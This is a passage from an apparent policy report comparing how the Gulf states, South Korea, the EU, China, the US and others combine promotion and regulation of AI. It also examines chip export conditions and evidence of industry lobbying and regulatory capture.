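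SDAIA was issuing penalties while the UAE still lacked a clear supervisor for a law of much the same age, which is evidence against the view that a promoter will not enforce. But enforcing data protection may itself help Saudi promotion, since foreign firms are more willing to store data in a country whose privacy law works. Decisions are also easy to count, so SDAIA gets credit for issuing them. A duty to test Humain's models before release would bring SDAIA less credit and could delay a company that SDAIA's own chairman leads.

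SDAIA has moved more slowly towards binding rules on AI itself. Its ethics principles (2023) and generative AI guidelines (2024) are voluntary. After the cabinet named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", SDAIA and other technology regulators issued a Responsible AI Policy, a National AI Risk Management Framework and a draft AI-First Policy, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). These documents could shape how public bodies buy and use AI, but none is a statute. Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law and has announced no formal process for making one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

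The draft Global AI Hub Law would not fill that gap, despite its name. The communications regulator, not SDAIA, put it out for consultation in April 2025. It would create three types of "AI hub", data centres that serve foreign governments or customers. Foreign law would apply to the data inside. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) uses the term "data embassies" to explain this arrangement. The foreign government would be the sole operator of a private hub, one of the three types, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). CMS notes that the government has not enacted the draft.

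If it did, the safety rules inside a hub might depend on the guest country. A country with a strict AI law could perhaps apply it to a system running near Riyadh, but if the guest country had no such law, it would impose no duties, and the draft would not add Saudi ones.

### Qatar

Qatar divides the work a little more. Its communications ministry leads AI strategy, while the National Cyber Security Agency enforces the 2016 data privacy law and in 2024 published voluntary guidelines on the secure use of AI. The state is also an owner through its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, which launched the AI company Qai in December 2025 and has invested in Anthropic.

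Qatar's central bank imposes the country's strictest AI obligations. Its September 2024 guideline requires banks and other licensed firms to manage the risks of their AI systems and to get its approval before launching a high-risk one. The central bank has no AI industry to promote and has long experience of what happens when banks fail. Either could explain why it went further than the ministry.

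### Which duties bind whom

On 8 December 2026 the UAE government announced a decree-law on AI in federal bodies, which Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) summarises. Federal bodies must assess and classify an AI system's risks before and during use. People must review the system's output, and do so more closely when the risk is higher. If a system plays a substantial part in a decision with legal effect on someone, the body must tell that person, subject to secrecy and security requirements. Existing rights of appeal remain.

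The decree-law also aims to speed up AI adoption, and it lets federal bodies use AI in their decisions without first amending each older law. It exempts private companies and free zones, though it covers contractors who carry out government tasks. G42 would presumably have to follow it when running a permit system for a ministry, but not when selling the same software to a private bank. The law also does not cover tools that only generate text, analyse information or make suggestions. An official who always follows a chatbot's advice could therefore fall outside the law, even though the result for the applicant would be much the same as with an automated decision. The cabinet has not yet issued the detailed controls, which will specify who is responsible for supervision.

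The cabinet approved a separate federal law on AI in health care earlier in 2026. It covers data governance, safety standards and patients' rights, according to GovConExec.

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own commercial law and courts, has gone further with private companies. Since 2023 its Regulation 10 has required organisations to tell people when an autonomous system processes their personal data. For high-risk processing, they must also meet certification requirements and appoint an officer responsible for the system. Morgan Lewis reports that the zone's data protection commissioner issues decisions and sanctions. The commissioner was still clarifying how existing duties apply to AI in June 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026). The DIFC imposes these duties even though it exists to attract foreign business,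 so promotion does not always lead to lighter rules. Banks may prefer to open offices in a place with a working regulator.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Level of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| UAE AI charter (2024) | Nobody, by law | 1 |
| UAE data protection law (2021) | Private companies outside the free zones that have their own data laws | 2 and 3 on paper, for personal data |
| UAE decree-law (2026) | Federal bodies and their contractors | 2 and 3 |
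| DIFC Regulation 10 (2023) | Organisations in the zone whose autonomous systems process personal data | 2, and 3 for high-risk uses |
| Saudi ethics principles and generative AI guidelines | Nobody, by law | 1 |
| Saudi data protection law | Public and private organisations | 2 and 3, for personal data |
| Qatari cybersecurity agency's AI guidelines (2024) | Nobody, by law | 1 |
| Qatari central bank's AI guideline (2024) | Licensed financial firms | 3, with prior approval for high-risk systems |

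All three states are thus at level 1 for the development and release of general-purpose models. Their governments can block online services, which gives them a crude version of level 4, but they have no published procedure for stopping a model because it failed a safety test. G42 made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and its board said at the end of 2025 that it would expand its safety frameworks.

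### Duties that come with American chips

Gulf companies also take on duties to the United States, whose government controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not set these out. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, published in January 2026 by the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested publicising them.

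The licence requirement for G42 lasted only until 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favourable export category. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and its cloud business Core42, no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. MGX still has to apply for licences, but the department promised to "favorably review" applications that involve it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The change did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain's conditions stayed in place.

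These conditions mainly keep the technology from being diverted or stolen. Suppose a hospital in Abu Dhabi uses G42's chips to run a diagnostic model that misses tumours. Patients are harmed, but G42 has probably broken no export condition. If G42 let a Chinese military laboratory use the same chips even briefly, it would face serious consequences from Washington, whether or not anyone was hurt. Keeping powerful computers away from hostile users does broadly protect the public, and secure data centres make it harder to steal a dangerous model. But a report to the Commerce Department on where chips are located gives Emirati patients no information about whether a model works.

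The department justified the July change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. None of the reasons Freifeld reported concerned the safety of AI systems. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the treatment of MGX and called on the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks. MGX had earlier used a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The sequence does not establish that the payment led to the treatment. Still, Gulf residents cannot rely on safeguards that a foreign government may relax for its own reasons.

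American pressure changed how G42 dealt with Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company could not "work with both sides" and would drop Chinese hardware suppliers, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). The UAE later agreed to cut AI ties with China in exchange for American technology. An Emirati government that can make its leading AI company give up Chinese suppliers could surely make it test a model. Weak bargaining power, which best explains Britain's caution, may also explain why the UAE imposes no testing duty on OpenAI, but not why it imposes none on G42.

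### Does ownership make a state more careful?

Gulf governments defend their arrangements partly by arguing that they are faster. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* presents the 2026 merger as a solution to fragmentation, which it calls the main barrier to using AI well in government. The argument has some merit for safety too, because nobody clearly enforced the law while several bodies shared responsibility for Emirati data. A single authority at least cannot blame another body for failing to enforce it.

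Ownership could also make a state more careful than a private company. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of causing 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 10, and a test would prevent that harm but cause a delay as bad as 6 units of harm. A private developer that expects to pay for only 30 per cent of any harm would count an expected loss of 3 and skip the test, while a state that owns the developer and cares about all its residents would count the full 10 and run it.

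The conclusion depends on state officials counting the whole loss. If they care only about failures that become public, and four out of five stay hidden, they count a loss of 2 and have less reason to test than the private developer had.

The UAE's response to threats against data centres in the country shows an owner taking precautions. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres there in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials have since considered spreading later phases of the project across the country, putting some facilities underground and adding air defences, backup power and cooling. But a missile strike is impossible to hide and destroys the owner's property, so this case does not show that an owner would take the same care over a model that wrongly rejects benefit claims, an error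 that can be hidden and leaves its property intact.

Critics therefore focus on whether problems would be exposed. The UAE's Federal National Council is advisory and rulers appoint half its members, while the Saudi king appoints every member of his consultative assembly. The Emirati press is largely state-owned. Al Bayan belongs to Dubai's government media company, and Aletihad to Abu Dhabi's. A journalist at either would take a considerable risk by investigating Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. Critics also fault the courts, although the DIFC's courts employ foreign judges and have a good reputation among businesses. Those courts hear mostly commercial disputes, however, and could not easily review a decision of the Abu Dhabi council.

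Past allegations against G42, whether or not they are true, support the critics' point about exposure. According to Fortune, the company has faced accusations of links to a phone app that others identified as spyware, and claims that it could have secretly gathered Americans' genetic material for the Chinese government. Both allegations became public through American journalists and officials, not through an Emirati regulator.

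### Closed records

Official media in Abu Dhabi openly report the overlapping posts and publish photographs of the board meetings, but they do not publish the council's minutes. Outsiders cannot tell whether Sheikh Tahnoon leaves the room when the council discusses G42, whether anyone has proposed a testing duty, or whether a G42 model has failed a test and gone into service anyway. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA has announced the kinds of data protection violation it penalised but has not named the violators, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats Humain like other companies. The redesign of the 5-gigawatt data centre project became public only because six people spoke to Reuters anonymously. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

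Capture is nearly impossible to test for in these conditions. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires separating the industry's efforts from the government's own aims, which may be impossible when Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and the council. If he objected to a draft rule, he might be protecting G42's profits, national security or his brother's economic plan. Capture within government would be easier to allege, but a critic would have to identify a safety commitment that the rulers had no authority to set aside, and in an absolute monarchy there may not be one.

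The light duties on Gulf developers could reflect capture within government or a sincere preference for growth. The rulers have announced that preference many times, but no free election has tested whether their residents share it. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if the cabinet published controls under the December decree-law that named a supervisor outside the AI authority, or if SDAIA published a decision that identified a state-owned company as the violator.

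## Comparison across countries: does combining the roles predict weaker obligations?

Gulf governments publish too little to show whether owning AI companies softens their safety rules. Most other governments publish their AI laws, so researchers can ask whether countries that combine promotion and regulation impose lighter safety obligations. On average they do, but there are so few cases that reclassifying one country can strengthen or erase the pattern.

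### Eleven regimes

The table shows the situation in December 2026. Its levels cover only duties on those who develop or release general-purpose AI models, so India's labelling rules and the Gulf's data protection laws do not count. Roles are "combined" if one ministry, agency or directorate both promotes AI and writes or enforces the main AI rules. Rules at level 2 or above count as "binding". The United States has two rows because its federal government and its states have taken different approaches.

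| Regime | Roles and rules | Promotes AI | Writes or enforces AI rules | Highest level on developers | Maximum penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Combined, binding | Ministry of Science and ICT | Same ministry | 3 | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Most fines deferred for at least a year from January 2026 |
| European Union | Combined for general-purpose models, binding | European Commission's digital directorate | Its AI Office; national authorities for most other systems | 4 | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for general-purpose models | High-risk duties moved to December 2027 and August 2028 |
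| Japan | Combined, voluntary | AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister | Same body, through guidance | 1 | None | None |
| Singapore | Combined, voluntary | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Same authority, through guidance | 1 | None | None |
| Australia | Combined, voluntary | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Same department, through guidance | 1 | None | Mandatory guardrails dropped in December 2025 |
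| India | Combined, voluntary | Ministry of Electronics and IT | Same ministry | 1 | None | Paper on a possible law overdue |
| Gulf states | Mostly combined, voluntary | State AI authorities and state-owned companies | Largely the same authorities | 1 | None | None |
| US, federal | Combined, voluntary | Department of Commerce, White House | Commerce's testing centre, by agreement | 1 at home; export controls can restrict foreign access | None for failing to test | None |
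| US, California | Separate, binding | Government Operations Agency | Attorney general | 2 | $1 million per violation | None |
| China | Separate, binding | National Development and Reform Commission, industry ministry | Cyberspace Administration, with others | 4, mainly for content | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | None |
| United Kingdom | Partly separate, voluntary | Business department | Cabinet Office, without powers over developers | 1 | None | Frontier AI bill postponed since 2024 |

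Two of the eight combined regimes have binding rules, compared with two of the three separate ones. This difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 165 ways to pick three regimes out of eleven, 46 (28 per cent) include at least two of the four with binding rules.

The result also depends on debatable coding choices. Britain's Cabinet Office handles both AI adoption and AI safety, and counting Britain as combined lowers the figure to 11 per cent. China's promotional ministries co-signed its main rules on generative AI, and counting China but not Britain as combined raises the figure to 62 per cent.

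### South Korea: a promoter that wanted to regulate

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT both promotes AI and enforces the Framework Act, a binding AI law that took effect on 22 January 2026. Parliament merged 19 bills to create it, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Articles 13 to 26 promote the industry through research funding, training data, data centres and help for start-ups. Articles 31 to 36 impose duties, which ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) describes individually. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must manage risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the ministry. Operators of "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as health care and loan assessment, need risk plans, human oversight and records. The ministry can inspect companies and order them to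 correct violations.

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the ministry, although it promotes AI, wanted such a law partly to extend its own authority. The division in charge of AI descends from a telecoms regulator that had already expanded from the post to phone networks and then to online platforms. A broad AI law gave it a claim to authority over a technology that other agencies also wanted to regulate. Putting promotion and regulation into one bill also offered something to both industry and its critics. Officials hinted to Park that promotion was the main aim, and that the duties were included to win support from citizen groups and progressive lawmakers.

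Park advised the ministry against copying the EU, works part-time for the presidential AI council and received ministry funding for his research, so he is well informed but not neutral. If he is right, giving one agency both roles can produce more regulation than an agency that only promotes AI would want, because agencies value authority as well as growth. The multitask model accounts for this only if authority is one of the agency's rewards.

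The ministry then softened the law's effect by deferring most fines and investigations for at least a year, except after serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US Commercial Service's guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Even after the grace period, the largest fine will be about $20,000. For a developer with annual sales of $100 billion, the EU's 3 per cent would be $3 billion. A large company therefore has little reason to fear the South Korean fine, though it may fear a corrective order or bad publicity.

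The ministry also narrowed the group of companies with duties. Park explains that it reinterpreted the law so that many businesses that deploy AI became "users" whom developers must protect. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a lender that builds its own loan-scoring model could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants that a model assessed them (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang said the law should rule out this argument, but did not say that it exempts such lenders. Applicants who do not know about the model cannot challenge its score. The ministry is revising its guidance on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

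Its budget heavily favours promotion. For 2027 the ministry plans to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to figures obtained by a lawmaker and reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024. As in India, chips distort the comparison, because one purchase of computing servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without it, the ratio is still about 84 to 1. The 2027 plan does, however, increase safety spending by 36 per cent.

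This comes closer to capture within government than anything in India or Britain, because parliament enacted the duties and the ministry that promotes AI then held back their enforcement. But regulators often have discretion over when to fine, and new laws commonly start with a grace period. The ministry also announced its plan and consulted on it. Showing capture would require evidence that the ministry exceeded its discretion.

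Korean lawmakers are also still proposing both to tighten and to loosen the law. They proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, while another would exempt simple image edits from labelling.

### The European Union: the combined office kept to its timetable

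The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It sits in DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy, which also manages EU funding for AI research and computing. The Commission is also promoting AI through its InvestAI programme, which aims to raise €200 billion (Mark and Morison, 2025, *Governing AI Decision-Making*).

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that analyses CVs or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of those duties would have applied. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (ComplexDiscovery). A job applicant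 rejected by a faulty CV filter in September 2026 therefore lacks protections that the original timetable would have provided.

National authorities, not the AI Office, are to enforce most of the postponed duties. The office's own powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. The Omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement role and banned further uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If combining the roles made the office reluctant to regulate, the duties it enforces should have been delayed first.

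This is only partial evidence against the claim, since the Commission that promotes AI also proposed the delay. The Commission had a practical reason, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, but it was also under pressure to deregulate. Park points to Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which blamed burdensome digital rules for weakening Europe's competitiveness, and to American criticism at the Paris AI summit in 2025. The European Parliament and the member states then approved the delay in public, which makes it look more like an open political choice than quiet neglect by an office with conflicting roles.

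### China: strict rules, mostly about content

China gives promotion and enforcement to different bodies. The industry and science ministries promote AI together with the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency. The Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content, leads enforcement. Under the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. Officials can suspend a service that seriously breaks the rules.

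These powers are stronger than those of most countries in the table, but their purpose is different. The measures ban content that threatens state power or social stability, and also address discrimination and privacy. Park lists four sets of Chinese AI rules, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labelling. None specifically requires a developer to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. China therefore reaches level 4 mainly for the kind of harm its enforcer exists to prevent. India's ministry, which combines the roles, is also stricter about content than about testing, so whether a country combines the roles does not explain this difference.

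China's separation of roles produced a strict first draft of the Interim Measures but did not keep the bodies that promote AI out of the final decision. The Cyberspace Administration published the draft alone in April 2023, with specific fines and a duty on providers to ensure that their training data was accurate. Six other bodies, including the planning commission and the industry and science ministries, joined it in issuing the final version that July. The final version dropped the specific fines, asked providers to take steps to improve accuracy, and exempted models that providers did not offer to the public. These changes are consistent with promotional influence, but companies and academics had also criticised the draft, and some of its demands were probably impossible to meet.

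### Japan, Singapore and Australia: three voluntary systems

Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) set up a headquarters, led by the prime minister, to plan national AI policy. The act directs AI businesses to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance. Park classes this as a "soft law" approach. Japan fits the claim that combining the roles goes with weaker obligations, but its parliament wrote the light duties into the statute, and there is no sign that a promotional body weakened a stricter law.

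Singapore also fits the claim. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority both develops and regulates the digital industry, and its AI frameworks and testing tools are voluntary. But the authority also houses the data protection commission, which can fine a large company up to 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore. A promoter can therefore hold serious powers, as Saudi Arabia's data authority also does. Singapore could presumably give the same body powers over AI developers, so its light AI rules appear to be a policy choice rather than an unavoidable result of combining the roles.

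Australia reversed its position on AI rules while the same department kept both roles. In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan dropped them in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute. As in India, an unchanged dual role cannot by itself explain the reversal. A new minister had taken over in May 2025. The Productivity Commission, an independent advisory body that does not run AI programmes, had also recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had checked for gaps in existing law, so the pressure for lighter rules came partly from outside the department.

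### The United States: testing by agreement

The US Department of Commerce promotes American AI exports, controls exports of advanced chips and tests frontier models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, does the testing. When Commerce renamed the institute in June 2025, it made it the industry's main contact for voluntary tests and assigned it to resist foreign regulation that the department considers too burdensome for American technology. Companies decide what such testers see, usually under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

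The federal government has also tried to limit what states can require. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Park describes, and called for a federal framework to override them. The order also told Commerce to identify state laws it considered onerous, so the department that tests models only by agreement helps choose which binding rules the government should challenge. Moving the testing centre out of Commerce would not have prevented this, because the order came from the president.

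An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's law has been in force since January 2026. It includes plans for a public computing cluster and imposes safety duties, so it combines promotion and regulation much as the Korean act does. But the attorney general enforces it and runs no computing programme. A legislature can therefore bargain over promotion and regulation in one bill without making one body responsible for both.

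In 2026 several proposals would have gone further than voluntary testing:

| Proposal | Who would check models | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind (July) | An industry-funded standards body under federal supervision | Submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of US deployment |
| Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (under negotiation in September) | The federal government | Possibly obtain approval before launching certain models |
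| Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Possibly third-party testers | Meet safety obligations for frontier developers |
| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | A new federal agency, which Casar called for | Pause the most advanced development |

White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* describes the three congressional proposals. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that would handle any such bill, said Congress must not "handcuff our country" while China continued. He thought lawmakers could not find the right approach without members of the industry, a reliance that risks information capture.

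Hassabis based his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Under his plan, a new body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. If testing became a condition of deployment, the United States would move from level 1 to level 3. It would reach level 4 if a failed test could block a release.

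An industry-funded body would face less pressure from a ministry's launch targets but more from the companies paying for it. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this risk to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA's rules require its public governors to outnumber those from industry, but public members can also have or acquire conflicts of interest.

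The article therefore recommends separating standards, testing tools and evaluation. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe", AI companies would help pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would have its own finances. This division seems sensible because a company gains more from influencing the standard than from influencing the tools used to apply it. But separate funding would not give the evaluator access to models.

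### What comparative studies have found

Mark and Morison examined what problem the United States, the EU and China each said they were solving. They used policy papers, regulatory proposals and government statements from 2020 to early 2025, chosen for their prominence and influence. The United States emphasised a gap in innovation, the EU a lack of trust and China a threat to stability. Yet Mark and Morison found that all three moved towards softer regulation after 2024.

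If three differently organised governments softened their rules at about the same time, a shared cause such as competition between them is a more likely explanation than their internal structure. The study cannot establish this, though, because it relies on prominent documents, which show how governments justify a policy better than how they enforce it. It also concentrates on algorithms in the public sector and ends before the changes of 2026.

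Park instead separates countries with one broad AI law, such as South Korea and Vietnam, from those that regulate particular uses, and observes that most leaders in AI development belong to the second group. But the breadth of a law doesn't determine how strict it is. China is in the second group and has level 4 powers, while South Korea is in the first and has a very small maximum fine.

Legal comparisons show large differences between laws that look alike. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that the Korean act shares the EU's tiered approach but bans no uses of AI and sets lower penalties. Such comparisons can establish what a statute requires, but they provide little evidence of whether a promotional ministry caused the difference. ITIF, a pro-innovation think tank, found the Korean duties too heavy, while Min called the law "largely an empty shell".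 They disagree partly because ITIF judges the law by the paperwork companies must do, and Min judges it by the penalties they could face.

### Why the table cannot settle the question

The eleven regimes are not independent cases. South Korea took much of its law's structure from the EU and the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill that later lapsed, according to Park. The Korean law's 10²⁶ threshold matches one in an American executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. The EU reconsidered its own rules under American pressure. When one government copies another's law, the copy is weak evidence of what that government's own structure would have produced.

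Having domestic developers could also make the rules stronger or weaker. A government may protect a domestic frontier developer from burdensome duties, but it also has more power over that developer than a foreign government does. Most leading developers are in the United States, where federal rules are voluntary, and China, where rules are binding. Australia and Singapore have no frontier developer to protect but, like Britain, have limited leverage over foreign ones. Sorting the 11 regimes by structure, domestic developers, market size and legal tradition would create 16 groups, even with only two categories for each factor.

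Comparing each country with its own past avoids some of these problems, since wealth and legal tradition change slowly. In Australia, India and the EU, policy changed while the same bodies remained responsible for promotion and regulation. Britain reorganised its departments, but five months later it had imposed no new duty on frontier developers. These cases suggest that how a government divides the two roles is at most one of several influences on what it writes into law. The effect on enforcement may be different, and South Korea will offer a clearer test after its grace period, when its ministry has to decide whether to penalise companies whose AI projects it has funded.

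## Records of lobbying, money and staff movement

Lobbying registers, meeting logs and career histories record some of the contact between companies and officials that precedes a law, which a comparison of laws leaves out. These records show that AI companies spend heavily and meet ministers often, but rarely show whether the spending or the meetings changed a safety rule.

### Interviews with policy experts

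For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the interviews lack the companies' own account.

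The interviewed experts looked at a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13. Influence over academics, often through research funding, came up in 10, and companies' control of information about their own models in 9. These counts don't measure how much each channel changed policy.

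Most of the experts interviewed did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's original concern. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, better pay for regulators, stricter conflict-of-interest checks, and research funding and computing that do not depend on industry. Most of the experts doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry's influence.

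### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. To find the other 75, they searched Google News for AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain around three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories, narrowed these to 683 by title keywords, judged 181 relevant and credible, and sampled 75 of those.

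Two researchers coded each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so applying the categories takes a lot of judgement. They settled their differences by discussion and recorded 249 instances. All but 11 of the Reuters articles contained at least one mechanism, but the researchers had selected articles about AI regulation, so this does not measure how common capture is.

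Attempts to shape research or public debate were the most common category, appearing in 55 articles. Evasion of the law came next, with companies disregarding existing law in 17 per cent of articles and stretching its meaning in 14 per cent. Many of these instances of evasion would fail Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company that breaks copyright law, for example, may do harm but has not influenced a regulator.

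Another mechanism on the list, "government adopting industry framing", often appeared alongside arguments about competitiveness. A minister with a promotion mission could reach the same view without industry influence, so the coding cannot distinguish capture by industry from capture within government.

News coverage also misses routine contact. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the private forum but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome.

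Written comments on proposed rules are a more complete record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies dominate by overwhelming officials with technical sources, at least in public comments. But companies that can brief ministers in person have less need to cite evidence in written comments.

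### Spending on lobbyists

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Their fourth-quarter earnings of $37.2 million were 38 per cent higher than a year earlier. Frontier developers spend less than the older technology companies but are catching up. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, taking its half-year total above its spending for all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*,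 2026).

The company totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so they overstate spending on AI rules. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter, a total with the same problem. Six companies employed 307 lobbyists in that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Wei and colleagues cite a more useful comparison of the two sides, in which industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

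Higher lobbying spending does not mean companies are getting the rules they want. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) linked the third-quarter rise to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. If companies lobby hardest when they expect strict rules, a year of record spending could end with stricter rules than a year of lower spending.

The digital industry's annual lobbying budget in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The industry had about 890 full-time lobbyists there, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated the budgets from the EU's transparency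 register. The budgets cover lobbying on all digital policy, not only AI.

### Who meets ministers

British ministers held 90 meetings with executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024, according to Democracy for Sale's *“Shocking” scale of Big Tech’s influence over Labour*. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) found that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met seven American technology and AI companies or their representatives 15 times in the first three months of 2025. Neither figure comes with a comparable count of meetings with civil society groups.

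Meeting totals are available for some departments. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) counted 2,480 meetings on all subjects between Britain's business department and 7,392 individuals and organisations from January 2023 to June 2024. It also separates private meetings from group ones, which matters because a company sharing a meeting with thirty participants has less chance to press its case.

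The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026) reports that in 2025 the 13 European commissioners involved in simplifying regulation held 84 per cent of their meetings with business and 7.8 per cent with civil society. Valdis Dombrovskis, who leads that work, met business in 182 of 184 meetings. These figures cover meetings on all subjects. For AI alone, 77 per cent of senior Commission members' meetings in 2023 were with industry, according to a figure cited by Wei and colleagues.

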